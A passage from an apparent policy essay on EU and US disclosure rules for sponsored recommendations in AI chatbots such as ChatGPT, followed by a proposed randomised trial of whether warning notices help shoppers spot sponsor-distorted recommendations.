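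Article 26 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to label each ad as an ad and to show on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it, and the main criteria used to choose its audience. Article 39 requires the largest platforms and search engines to keep a public, searchable archive of their ads, which is close to the record for auditors recommended above.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Its search function is now subject to duties including risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Shortly before the designation, OpenAI had begun showing ads in ChatGPT in 31 European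 countries, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

ChatGPT's ad obligations depend on whether it is classed as an online platform or a search engine. Article 26 refers to online platforms, while Article 39 also covers very large search engines. Read literally, these articles require OpenAI to archive ChatGPT's ads but may not require it to give users the details in Article 26. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform. It is also unclear whether the designation covers answers that ChatGPT writes without searching, since it concerns the search function.

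The EU rule most relevant to the paid hotel is in ordinary consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from giving search results without clearly disclosing paid ads or payments for a higher ranking. Its definition of ranking applies whatever technology presents the products, so it probably covers a hotel list written by a chatbot.

American law would reach a similar result on different grounds. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, and its Endorsement Guides call for clear disclosure of any unexpected connection between an endorser and a seller that could affect how much people trust the endorsement. In 2020 the company behind LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, agreed to pay $350,000 to settle FTC charges that it had sold higher rankings while calling them objective. A company that sold its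 assistant's top recommendation and called it impartial would be in much the same position.

| Rule | What people must see | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | That they are dealing with AI | Sponsors, instructions, memories |
| Regulation 2024/900 | That an ad is political, who sponsors it, and how it was targeted | AI chatbots |
| DSA, Articles 26 and 39 | That an ad is an ad, who is behind it, and its main targeting criteria; a public archive for the largest services | Influences other than ads; Article 26 may not cover search engines |
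| EU consumer law | Paid ads and payments for ranking in search results | How the payment changed the results |
| FTC rules and guides | Unexpected connections between endorser and seller | Most influences that involve no payment, unless they mislead people |

These rules cover sponsorship fairly well, at least on paper. They do much less about an outdated memory, or a ban on mentioning competitors that leaves a customer with a truthful but incomplete answer. They also don't require the operator to show the answer the customer would have received without the payment. The nearest precedent for such a requirement is Article 38 of the DSA, under which the largest platforms and search engines must offer a version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user. A similar duty for paid placements would give travellers the second button in the notice above.

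### A trial that could settle whether a notice works

The trial needs both sound and distorted answers, each with and without notices, and it must last long enough for people to get used to the notices. Suppose participants receive a weekly budget and choose five household products a week for six weeks, using a shopping assistant. They get some of the products they choose. In six of the 30 choices, a sponsor's payment has moved a worse product to the top of the assistant's recommendations, such as a kettle that costs more than an otherwise identical one.

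The researchers should generate every answer in advance, with and without the sponsor's line. An answer would count as distorted only if the line made the recommendation worse. Otherwise, if the line usually had no effect on the model's recommendations, the trial would label many good answers as distorted.

It would be a mistake to add notices to answers at random. The notices would then be as common on sound answers as on distorted ones, and people would be right to ignore them. The researchers should instead assign people at random to a group with notices or a group without. In the group with notices, software would flag 90% of the distorted answers and 5% of the sound ones, or whatever error rates a real detector has. All four combinations of influence and notice would then occur, in realistic proportions. The main result would be

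effect of the notice = (S₁ − D₁) − (S₀ − D₀)

Here S is the share of sound recommendations that people follow, and D is the share of distorted ones they follow. The subscript is 1 for the group with notices and 0 for the group without. The result is the improvement in discrimination between sound and distorted recommendations.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

people per group ≈ 15.7 × variance of one person's score / (smallest effect worth detecting)²

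The figure of 15.7 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. If people follow about 60% of recommendations and differ moderately in how discerning they are, the variance is about 0.07. Detecting an improvement of five percentage points would then take about 450 people per group. A trial of that size could also detect a drop of about ten percentage points in a notice's benefit between the first two weeks and the last two.

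Two more groups would make the trial much more useful. One would see a permanent line saying that the shop has sponsors. The other would see no notice, but the assistant would always show a table of prices and independent ratings before recommending anything. If the table worked as well as the notice, operators could protect people without asking them to read about sponsorship.

The researchers should decide beforehand what counts as success. A reasonable standard is that, in the last two weeks, people with the notice are still better at telling sound recommendations from misleading ones, and that they follow nearly as many sound recommendations as they would without it. Recording how much money people lost would also help, because a notice that prevents one bad laptop purchase may save more than one that prevents ten bad kettle purchases. A seventh week without notices would show whether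 people had learned to check for themselves or had come to depend on being warned. Participants would have to agree in advance to receive some misleading advice, and the researchers should refund anything it cost them.
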